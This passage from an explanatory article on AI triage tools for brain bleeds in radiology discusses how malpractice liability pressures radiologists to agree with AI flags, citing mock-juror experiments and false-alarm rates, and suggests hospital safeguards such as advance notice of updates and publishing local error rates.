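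Before the new version goes live, the hospital should show radiologists those six scans alongside similar bleeds that the new version caught. The hospital can do this only if the manufacturer tells it about updates in advance. Even if the new version caught every bleed the old one did in a test on 200 bleeds, the test couldn't rule out new misses in up to 1.5% of bleeds.

### How liability encourages agreement

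Fear of a lawsuit can also affect how radiologists use a tool. In a survey cited by *Radiologist burnout*, more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named it as a source of stress. The same paper says some institutions permanently store AI findings with the images. A lawyer could use these records to show that the AI found a bleed and the radiologist dismissed it.

*The radiologist-AI workflow and the risk of medical malpractice claims*, by Michael Bernstein and colleagues (*Nature Health*, March 2026), reports an experiment on how jurors might respond to a radiologist's missed brain bleed. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the design. Online, 282 adults read about a 50-year-old with a suspected stroke. An AI correctly flagged the head CT as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient then received t-PA, a clot-dissolving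 drug, which worsened the bleed and caused permanent brain damage.

| What the radiologist did | Participants who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Read the scan once, knowing that the AI had flagged it | 106 of 142 (74.7%) |
| Read it without the AI, then again with the AI's result | 74 of 140 (52.9%) |

The 95% confidence interval for the 22-percentage-point difference, calculated from these counts, is about 11 to 33 points. One sentence in AJMC's article reverses the result, but Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* confirms the direction.

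AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that jurors may see two readings as careful judgement and a single reading as passive deference to the machine. Deference doesn't fit this case, because the radiologist who read once had contradicted the machine. Participants may instead have thought that a radiologist who read twice had made more effort.

The experiment measured blame, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that reading twice prevents missed bleeds. Participants judged an invented case online, and real trials may turn out differently. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that two readings take longer and leaves each practice to weigh the time against the legal protection. A radiologist using a triage tool could truthfully claim to have first read the scan without AI only if the hospital had hidden the tool's flag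 during that reading.

An earlier experiment by Bernstein's group shows the pressure to agree with the AI more clearly. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that about half of the participants sided with the patient when both the AI and the radiologist missed a brain bleed. Missing a bleed that the AI had found hurt the radiologist's defence. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* reports that research on AI in precision medicine also found potential jurors favourable to doctors' use of AI.

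A radiologist who sees no blood on a flagged scan therefore has a legal reason to report "possible bleeding" anyway. But at 2% prevalence, only about 3% of such scans contain a bleed, as calculated earlier, so if radiologists always deferred to the flag, some patients with a stroke could needlessly go without t-PA. In a 2023 experiment by Bernstein and colleagues, radiologists who believed the hospital would keep the AI's result raised slightly more false alarms, which may reflect a mild form of this pressure.

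When the AI fails to flag a bleed, by contrast, a radiologist who also misses it can expect less blame, which weakens one incentive to search carefully.

Telling jurors about the AI's errors reduces the blame they place on a radiologist, whether the radiologist agreed with the AI or overruled it. When participants in the earlier experiment learned how often the AI's negative results were wrong, the share siding with the patient after both the AI and the radiologist missed an abnormality fell from a half to a third. Bernstein says that people who knew the AI's error rate were also more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with it. A hospital that records its tool's local error rates could give radiologists some protection when they overrule a flag. It should also keep its reviews of disagreements separate from discipline, because radiologists who expect to be punished for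 disagreeing with the tool can avoid punishment by agreeing with it.
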